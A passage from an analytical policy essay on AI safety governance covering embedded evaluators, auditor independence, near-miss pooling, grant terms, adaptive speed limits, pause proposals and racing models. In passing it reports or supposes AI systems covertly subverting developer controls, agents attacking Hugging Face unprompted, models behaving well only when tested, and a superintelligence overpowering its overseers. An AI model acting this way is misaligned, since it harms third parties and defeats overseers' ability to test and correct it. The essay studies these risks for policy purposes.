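| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's AI development, including how far AI speeds it up | Six people; the company can require redactions but cannot block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months; the company can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
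| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest training run by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, partly to monitor training | Findings go mainly to the company's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

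Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has unusually clear terms with OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The most serious limit is that Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which the public knows least about.

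Apollo Research looks for AI models that covertly work against their developers. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential.

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026),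 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role in particular looked like contract work.

More access has not so far led to more published evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), working only from the company's document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the new access. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The new terms are still an improvement because METR could tell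 readers about these redactions, but readers have to take more on trust.

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks fall far short of that, though Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Whether paid evaluators stay independent

An evaluator who depends on a company for money may go easy on it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this from outside AI, through a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned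 auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment supports public funding of evaluators, as long as the funder also chooses them. METR already avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, and has not accepted money from AI companies. But it discloses on its website that it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them.

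But companies can influence an evaluator without paying it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI company employees and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR had itself disclosed the social ties. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also acknowledged that METR's reliance on good relations with the companies had affected its process and some of its judgement calls.

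Gyges's argument about access is the most persuasive, because more donations to METR would not solve that problem. A government could solve it by making access a legal duty or a condition of something developers want. METR's willingness to publish uncomfortable findings about Anthropic counts somewhat against the claim that it is captured, but it doesn't show how METR would act if a finding threatened a major release. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking jobs at companies they had assessed would help. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about a thousand times what METR wanted for a year of one of its main projects. No public grant can outbid an offer like that, though Goodfire reportedly declined it.

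### Pooling results and near misses

Developers can pool the cost of a safe test without the harm to outsiders that pooling the cost of a risky release could cause. Each of the five developers pays 0.6 for information worth 1.6, so again they need no subsidy.

The pool should also cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The earlier calculation left them out, and ten trials without a catastrophe lowered the chance of danger only from 10% to 6.2%. Suppose instead that in each trial a dangerous technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 45% chance of causing a near miss, while a safe one causes neither. If five developers run two trials each and share all their results, ten trials with no catastrophe or near miss lower the chance of danger to about 0.01%. If each developer sees only its own near misses, the chance falls only to about 1.8%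 for a developer that had none in its two trials, when no one's trials caused a catastrophe.

If there had been a near miss, reporting it would have warned all five developers at once. The developer who had it may prefer to keep quiet, since a report could bring bad publicity, a lawsuit or regulatory scrutiny. To encourage reporting in aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI scheme could likewise protect developers from penalties for what they report, but not from penalties for harm they cause or conceal. It should admit only developers who contribute, because otherwise some will read everyone else's reports without filing their own.

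A developer could most easily game such a pool by contributing only dull results. It might also classify an incident as too minor to report. Under OpenAI's framework, the company considers whether the law requires it to report an incident, or whether telling outsiders is otherwise advisable, which leaves much to its own judgement. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's incident records could check whether the reports are complete.

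Some pooling already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for tests, VentureBeat reported. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public AI models, and had later probed its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so any grant to one should include money for security.

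### Credit for disclosure instead of secrecy

With an exclusive right to its results, a developer could cover its loss of 1.4 on the test by charging each of the other four developers slightly more than 0.35. But a frontier AI developer that doesn't buy a rival's evidence of danger may release a system that harms everyone, whereas an oil company that doesn't buy data from wells risks only its own money.

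The rewritten remedy would reward a developer for making the evidence available. The reward has to be worth more than 1.4. It might be a refund of regulatory fees, an advantage in bidding for government contracts, or public recognition. It should never be an exemption from a later safety check, because that would add danger.

Developers would have an incentive to publish only reassuring results, or to split one finding into several to collect more credit. Medicine partly solves the first problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results never appear. A funder could do the same with AI tests and give equal credit for reassuring and worrying results. It could discourage splitting by awarding credit for each registered question instead of each publication.

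Full publication isn't always desirable, because some evidence would help attackers break a model's safeguards or show rivals how to build a better one. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the information redacted from METR's report was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White declined to give the committee the full version, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

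Both of White's reasons can be true, and the second may even concern public safety. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also give the second reason. A disclosure credit could require the developer to publish its evidence of danger and give the rest to a public evaluator, who would have to keep it confidential. The evaluator could then say whether the withheld part supported the published conclusion. Under the Transluce agreement, the full findings go instead to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but is not a public authority.

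### The terms of one grant

Suppose each unit in the example is $1 million, and a government fund wants to know whether a new model tries to evade monitoring when it works as a programmer inside the company. The test costs $3 million. A grant of $1.5 million would leave the developer only $100,000 better off than if nobody ran the test, so it would refuse any conditions that cost it more than that. The fund therefore offers $2.4 million, which leaves a margin of $1 million, on these terms:

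1. The developer states a claim for the test to check, such as "the monitors will catch the model if it tries to disable them", and agrees with the fund beforehand on what would disprove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around claims like this.
2. The fund chooses an outside evaluator and pays it separately. The evaluator can talk to any employee who works on the model or its monitors.
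3. The model has no connection to the internet or to systems that real customers use. The evaluator can stop the test at any time.
4. The fund's reviewers must estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the test at no more than 0.01%, and must find no alternative that offers a better balance of information and risk.
5. The developer cannot use the test tasks, or the model's answers to them, to train a model to score better.
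6. The evaluator reports any serious danger to the fund within a day and sends it the full results within 30 days. The other four developers receive everything they need to check their own models.
7. The fund publishes the results within 90 days, leaving out only details that would help attackers or reveal how to build a more capable model. The evaluator can say whether those omissions affected its conclusions.
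8. The developer waits until 30 days after the fund has the full results before it releases the model more widely. Neither the grant nor a good result counts as approval.
9. The payment does not depend on whether the model passes. The fund holds back $800,000 until publication and bars a developer who breaks the terms from further grants for five years.

At the 0.01% limit, the test's expected harm is $1 million, so the five developers and the public together still gain about $4 million. The dispute over flu experiments showed that reviewers cannot measure a risk that small with any precision, so the third term matters more than the number in the fourth.

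The developer may find the eighth term the most expensive. If being first to market were worth $10 million and a month's delay lost a fifth of that, the delay would cost $2 million, twice the margin, and the developer would decline the grant. The fund could raise its offer to $3.5 million, which is still below the $6.4 million the results are worth to the other four developers. It could instead start the test earlier, so the wait ended before the planned release.

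The penalties in the ninth term would not deter a developer with that much to gain from hiding a bad result, so the evaluator, not the developer, sends the results to the fund.

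## The case for slowing or stopping until more is known

The grant described above would make a developer wait a month between a test and a wider release. Some economists want delay on a much larger scale, slowing the development of AI as well as its release, and since September 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for this too. Others think developers should stop altogether. Both groups believe that waiting can provide knowledge or safety that trials could provide only at too great a risk.

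### When knowledge arrives with time

Gans assumed that people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, so they learn little by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumed that people learn more as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology, and found that adoption should usually be slow at first.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector would do better with the old technology, but some of those that had already adopted the new one cannot go back. For example, they suggest that once secondary school pupils rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if they clearly harm learning.

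Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the chance that one is, and λ the rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds that one is coming by e^(−λ). If a sector can produce O with the old technology or N with the new one, it should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)].

Here η is the chance that the sector cannot go back, δ is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of N, ρ is the discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The left side is what the sector gains now by adopting, and the right side is its expected loss from being unable to go back.

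Suppose the new technology starts out 25% more productive than the old one, which does not improve, and people discount the future at 5% a year. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is 10% a year. Each sector that adopts has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and the damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should adopt if the technology grows 2% a year | Sectors that should adopt if it grows 4% a year |
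|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 13% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 52% | 25% |
| 15 | 5% | 100% | 51% |
| 20 | 3% | 100% | 96% |

Adoption accelerates because halving the chance of a disaster at least doubles the net damage that a planner can accept in a sector. Adoption is slower when the technology improves faster, even though people would seem to have more reason to want a better technology soon. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when most of that benefit lies far in the future. In the example, one year's output is about 3% of the technology's total value at 2% growth and about 1% at 4%.

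Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, because the sectors where AI harms society most are not always those where it most harms the companies using it. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which may be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. Separate taxes for each sector would correct this. If a government cannot set them, it may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

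The model fits dangers that people can recognise before a technology is widely used, and Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many kinds of misuse are like that. It fits less well if the danger comes from a future system that nobody has built, because ten years without serious harm from today's systems would be little evidence of whether that system is safe.

Even where years without a disaster are informative, they reassure people only slowly about a catastrophe. If the damage in every sector were 1,000 times output, the planner in the 2% case would wait about 63 years before adopting the technology anywhere. The wait would be longer if limiting use did not limit the damage.

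### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about most technologies both by using them and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* allows for both, and for cases where the two depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a system widely for some time.

Suppose an AI system has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Full use of it is worth 1 a year to society if it is safe and −2 if it is dangerous. The developer can raise the level of use but never lower it. It chooses a level now and again in a year, and the second choice lasts five years. If the system is dangerous and nobody uses it in the first year, research has a 50% chance of revealing the danger. If use is at 10% of the full level that year, the chance of discovering the danger is 80%.

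With full use from the start, society would lose 1.2 on average. Waiting a year, then going ahead unless research had exposed a danger, would gain 1.0. Starting at 10% use would gain about 1.9, even though a system that proved dangerous would stay at 10% permanently. The regulator therefore caps use at 10% for the first year and lifts the cap if no danger has been found. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such a rule an adaptive speed limit. It caps how far the technology can advance in each period, and the cap changes with what the regulator learns.

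A developer who bore only a tenth of the losses would choose full use immediately. Under the cap, it would start at 10% of full use. If it also had a private test that caught half of all dangerous systems, it would not launch a system that failed the test, and society's expected gain would rise to about 2.5.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that something similar holds in general. Under the right cap, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, using only what it knows. This holds whatever else the developer learns, and whether the developer is too bold because it escapes some of the harm or because it captures too much of the gain. As with their earlier hard limit, a developer that holds back has seen a reason for caution that society would share. No rule can guarantee more, because the developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

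A regulator may later be tempted to change its rule if it learns something about the developer that makes the rule look wasteful, or if it loses the will to enforce the rule as the technology advances. The developer might also speed up or slow down to influence the next version of the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the full guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon.

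Their proof shows that a rule giving the full guarantee must impose the same cap and must not penalise a developer for going right up to it. Such a rule could still pay the developer a bonus for going that far, but a developer who saw private signs of danger might then carry on to collect the money. Once the developer was under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, so it would not keep to the rule. A plain cap avoids this problem because it includes no bonus.

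A technology can also become safer over time, as researchers find ways to prevent harm and governments write laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to the model by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is more advanced. An adaptive speed limit remains the best rule, but the limit now has to reflect the value of waiting.

To decide where to set the cap, a regulator needs its own estimates of the benefits, the danger and the rate of learning, because the guarantee doesn't specify a level. The regulator also needs a way to measure how advanced a system is. The model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover what happens when there is a rival that the regulator can't control.

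### What AI companies proposed in autumn 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The same day, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar call that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of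 the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe. The essay did not specify a rate of progress.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment.

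The legal waiting period is the closest of the autumn proposals to Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, because an agency could extend it in response to bad news. But there is no agreed measure of "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could argue that a new model was only a small improvement. The 14-day pledge sets a length of time but doesn't require Anthropic to reach any particular result before the time runs out. Anthropic also decides which models the pledge covers.

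The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Anthropic also postponed one large training run by six weeks. The group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate.

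These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own model of AI progress. They are plausible partly because none of the measures stops research. The previous AI model continues the work while a new one is delayed.

OpenAI's proposals would limit how capable a system can become, but not how quickly developers reach that limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model has low perplexity if it usually gives a high probability to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they would help competitors see how far the company had got.

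Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithm is natural, a model at that level gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

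Perplexity per token is a flawed measure because it depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. They therefore have lower perplexity per token and would seem closer to any limit. If two models predict a word equally well, but one reads it as two tokens and the other as one, the first has half the log-perplexity per token. Measuring per character would fix this if everyone used the same text. It would be harder to account for abilities that a model gains after its initial training on text, or from working in large teams.

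Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted Pachocki's idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

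Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A threshold also requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can enforce such a cap without deciding how dangerous a model is, but the cap would also slow harmless research.

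### The argument from the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want AI development to stop. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the builders of a superintelligence would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered, without a proper test beforehand.

Advocates of slowing or stopping divide AI development into the time before any system is powerful enough to defeat humanity and the time after. In the first period, a system that misbehaves can do only limited harm, and its developers can correct it. Once a system is powerful enough, it would succeed if it wanted to defeat humanity, and nobody would be able to correct it. Developers can test their safety methods only on the weaker systems, but the methods have to work on the stronger one.

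A realistic test would have to give the AI system a chance to overpower the people trying to control it, which would expose everyone to the danger the test was meant to avoid. Developers could fake that chance, but a sufficiently capable system might notice and behave well only because it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how the system would behave outside it.

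Trials that end without harm could be even weaker evidence of safety than in the earlier calculation. A system that attacked only when it was sure to win would pass every test, just as a safe one would, so passing even ten thousand tests would not change a 10% estimate of the danger. Releasing the system would show whether it was dangerous, but too late for anyone to act on the result.

Engineers sometimes succeed at things they could not fully rehearse. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building superintelligence to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers cannot reach a probe after launch, and several probes have failed because of mistakes that would have been easy to fix on the ground. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. A secure computer has to withstand attackers who search for its weaknesses. They argue that superintelligence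 would combine all these difficulties, and that its builders understand their machines far less well than engineers in the other fields do, because training produces an AI system's behaviour without anyone designing its inner workings.

The argument depends on a sharp enough difference between the last system that could not win and the first that could. If AI improves in small steps, developers will have many systems close to the threshold, and faults in one may resemble faults in the next. Amodei draws a lesson of this kind from the attack on Hugging Face, which caused little damage but showed how such a group can behave. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that warnings will come, since developers may patch the fault they saw without removing its cause. A later section examines how far test results carry over to more capable systems, which is partly an empirical question.

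Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty that would ban the development of more powerful AI and supervise large collections of advanced chips, with a suggested threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. On their view, paying developers to test new frontier systems would be a mistake if it helped build systems that nobody should build. A funder who agreed with them could still pay for research on existing models or on ways to verify a treaty.

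Others who favour stopping give more weight to uncertainty about where the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after the 14-day pledge. Even six more generations of models, at 14 days each, would add up to only twelve weeks.

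### What would happen during the wait

The most practical objection to delay is that a developer who stores a model for a year without studying it knows no more about it at the end. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn just by waiting, but only because a disaster would happen on its own, so time without one is evidence of safety.

Amodei thought this objection was decisive in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so Amodei likened studying their faults to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were capable enough to show many of the faults that worry researchers. Amodei now believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

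The value of a delay depends on how fast that research reduces the risk. In the five-developer example, a release with a 1% risk of catastrophe is harmful on balance until the risk falls to about 0.1%. That would take a little over three years if research halved the risk each year and about 22 years if it cut the risk by a tenth each year, while with no useful research the release would never become worthwhile.

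A legally required delay does not ensure that anyone does the research, because developers can also free-ride on each other's safety work. A delay therefore strengthens the case for publicly funding research that gathers evidence safely.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough and thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. Lifland also thinks developers should not build existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to make them safe. A complete stop is harder to defend because researchers would have no new systems to study. They could keep studying existing models for some time, since these are still far from fully understood, but what they learned might not apply to a superintelligence.

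### Rivals who keep going

A developer that holds back only delays the danger if a competitor will take the same risk three months later. This is why OpenAI asks for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and why Amodei wants governments to help companies coordinate.

Coordination between countries is harder. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said that the leading developers would all have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the proposal did not seem to be a genuine call for a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described it as an extremely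 complex form of arms control.

OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever raised the same difficulty earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*. They argued that because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying, stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. A ban on collections of more than a few chips would certainly need intrusive inspections, and it would get harder to enforce as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

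Those who favour delay disagree about what to do if China will not join. Amodei rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China, such as maintaining export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

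Lifland thinks safety requires years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow them. Lifland proposes that the United States first pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. This conditional pause is less risky than an unconditional one, though any lead lost during it would be hard to regain.

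Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can win the race, because a superintelligence that its builders could not control would kill them along with everyone else. If governments came to believe this, each would have a selfish reason to stop and to make sure others did too. But a government that thought the risk was small would see a treaty as a way for its rivals to take away an advantage. The prospects for a treaty depend on whether evidence of danger convinces governments that now disagree about the risk.

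### The benefits of going faster

If AI will bring cures for major diseases, each year of delay will also mean the deaths of people it could have saved. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay appears to sacrifice little, partly because the technology keeps improving while people wait to use it. Slowing development, as Amodei and Altman propose, would postpone the improvements too. With a discount rate of 5%, postponing all of AI's benefits by a year reduces their value by about 5%. Counting only those benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing them all by about five percentage points. If a catastrophe would also destroy existing things worth as much as all the future benefits of AI, a reduction of about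 two and a half points is enough.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and expects a year of safety research to halve it should therefore accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 2% should refuse, because even eliminating the risk would not justify waiting a year. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if developers continue with anything like their present methods, so they would accept a delay of decades. In this calculation, they could disagree with an optimist about delay even if both valued the cures equally.

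## Whether developers now experiment too little or too much

The value of a delay also depends on what developers would do without one. If they already release new systems too early, a subsidy for release would make them release even earlier. If they wait for one another, as rivals do in the standard theory, encouraging release could help, at least for systems whose failures would be small or reversible. In Pitsuwan's model, developers could release either too early or too late when an accident did only temporary harm. Which error AI developers make depends largely on how much they gain by going first and how much they can learn by waiting.

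### Two firms that can test or release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two rival firms, each with a new AI system that may be dangerous and two periods in which to sell it. A firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals for certain whether it is dangerous, or spend that period testing it. The test never flags a safe system, but it detects a dangerous one only with some probability, called the test's precision. Only the firm that ran the test sees the result. A firm that waits can still release in the second period, after seeing its own test result and anything its rival's release has revealed.

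A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system. A dangerous system causes a catastrophe as soon as a firm releases it, and the firm then pays L in liability and withdraws it. Firms that release together split the profit or the liability. If one firm releases first and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other enters.

The two systems may also share faults, because developers build them in similar ways. Choi and colleagues represent this with a correlation between 0 and 1. At 1, either both systems are safe or both are dangerous, so a firm can learn whether its own system is safe from what happens when its rival releases first.

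Suppose the correlation is 1, k is 0.8, L is 1 and both periods count equally. The formulas then give these expected profits for each firm:

| What the firms do in the first period | 57% chance of danger, precision 0.75 | 57% chance of danger, precision 0.9 | 63% chance of danger, precision 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.055 |
| One releases: profit of that firm | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.036 |
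| One releases: profit of the firm that waits | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.074 |
| Both wait | 0.090 | 0.161 | 0.047 |

The chances of danger at which firms release look absurdly high because a catastrophe here costs a firm no more than one period's profit.

With a 57% chance of danger and the weaker test, each firm earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Releasing also maximizes their joint profit. With the better test, each firm would earn 0.161 if both waited, compared with 0.145 if both released immediately. But a firm that released alone while the other waited would earn 0.204, so both release immediately. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

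With a 63% chance of danger and the weaker test, the firms make the opposite mistake and experiment too little. If one firm released, their joint profit would rise from 0.094 to 0.110. But that firm would earn only 0.036, less than the 0.047 it earns if both wait, while its rival would learn from the result and earn 0.074. So neither releases. This is ordinary free-riding, and it occurs even though going first brings a large advantage in this market.

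Better tests alone therefore won't necessarily delay a release. At a 57% chance of danger, raising the precision from 0.75 to 0.9 changed which choice would maximize the firms' joint profit, but not the choice they made. Even a perfect test might not be enough, because although each firm would be willing to wait if it expected its rival to wait, it would still earn more by releasing if it expected its rival to release. Reducing the first-mover advantage works better in this example. If the first firm to release kept 65% of the market instead of 80%, both firms would wait at a precision of 0.9.

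Choi and colleagues also analyse lower correlations. With the same k and L, both firms release immediately whenever the chance of danger is below 50%, which maximises their joint profit. The typical error is releasing too early when the chance is between 50% and about 62%, and waiting too long when it is between 62% and 73%, though neither error occurs at every combination of precision and correlation. Above 73%, both firms wait, which again maximises their joint profit.

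In the range where firms tend to release too early, greater similarity between their systems makes that error more likely. Similarity gives each firm a reason to wait, because it can learn more from the other. But it also makes it more likely that if one firm's system is safe, its rival's is too, and then a firm gains more by getting to the market first.

### How much liability would change

Joint profit is a poor standard for judging a release that could harm the public. Choi and colleagues therefore add a benefit C to consumers from a safe system and a total harm D to society from a dangerous one. A single firm chooses the right time to release if its liability is

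L = D / (1 + C).

The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefits. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should bear half the harm. With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint profit with what is good for society, but they may still race each other.

Suppose C is 1, D is 1,000 and the precision is 0.9, with everything else as before. An early release is better for society than waiting only if the chance of danger is below 0.25%. With the correct liability of 500, both firms would release at any risk up to 0.29%, and might at risks up to 0.32%. If L stayed at 1, they would release at risks up to at least 59%. In this example, competition raises the cutoff only slightly, while inadequate liability raises it by a factor of more than 200. But a firm that earns 1 per period cannot pay 500, so the liability rule is hardest to apply to the worst harms.

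The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system and that its rival survives to learn from the release. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an early release has no informational value if the firm cannot withdraw the system. In that case, the main reason to call waiting a mistake disappears. Their policy analysis concentrates on catastrophes large enough that society does best if neither firm releases early.

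One of their proposals, public support for models with openly published weights, conflicts with the assumption about withdrawal. It would weaken the first-mover advantage by giving customers cheaper alternatives, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so it would be a risky way to slow a race between highly capable systems. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, which could make AI systems less alike without that drawback.

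### Whether a shared loss deters anyone

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm loses nothing directly when its rival causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. In this race, a catastrophe caused by either player harms both.

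The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise, each player loses D. The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

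Suppose I is 10, π is 90%, D is 1,000 and the winner takes everything. A player will race for any prize above 11, but the prize must exceed 122 for the leader to do better than if nobody deployed, and 233 for the two players together to do better. Tan calls the gap between the racing threshold of 11 and the leader's break-even point of 122 the "suicide region". If D doubles, the gap widens because the leader's break-even point rises to 233 while the racing threshold stays at 11. The two players' combined break-even point rises to 456.

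The algebra is correct, but the result depends on what the rival will do if a player holds back. Tan assumes the rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If nobody would deploy instead, holding back is worth 0, and the possible loss counts in full. The loss also counts if the rival would deploy later and more safely. If the extra time raised π from 90% to 92%, the follower's expected loss would fall from 100 to 80, and a player would race only for a prize above 33.

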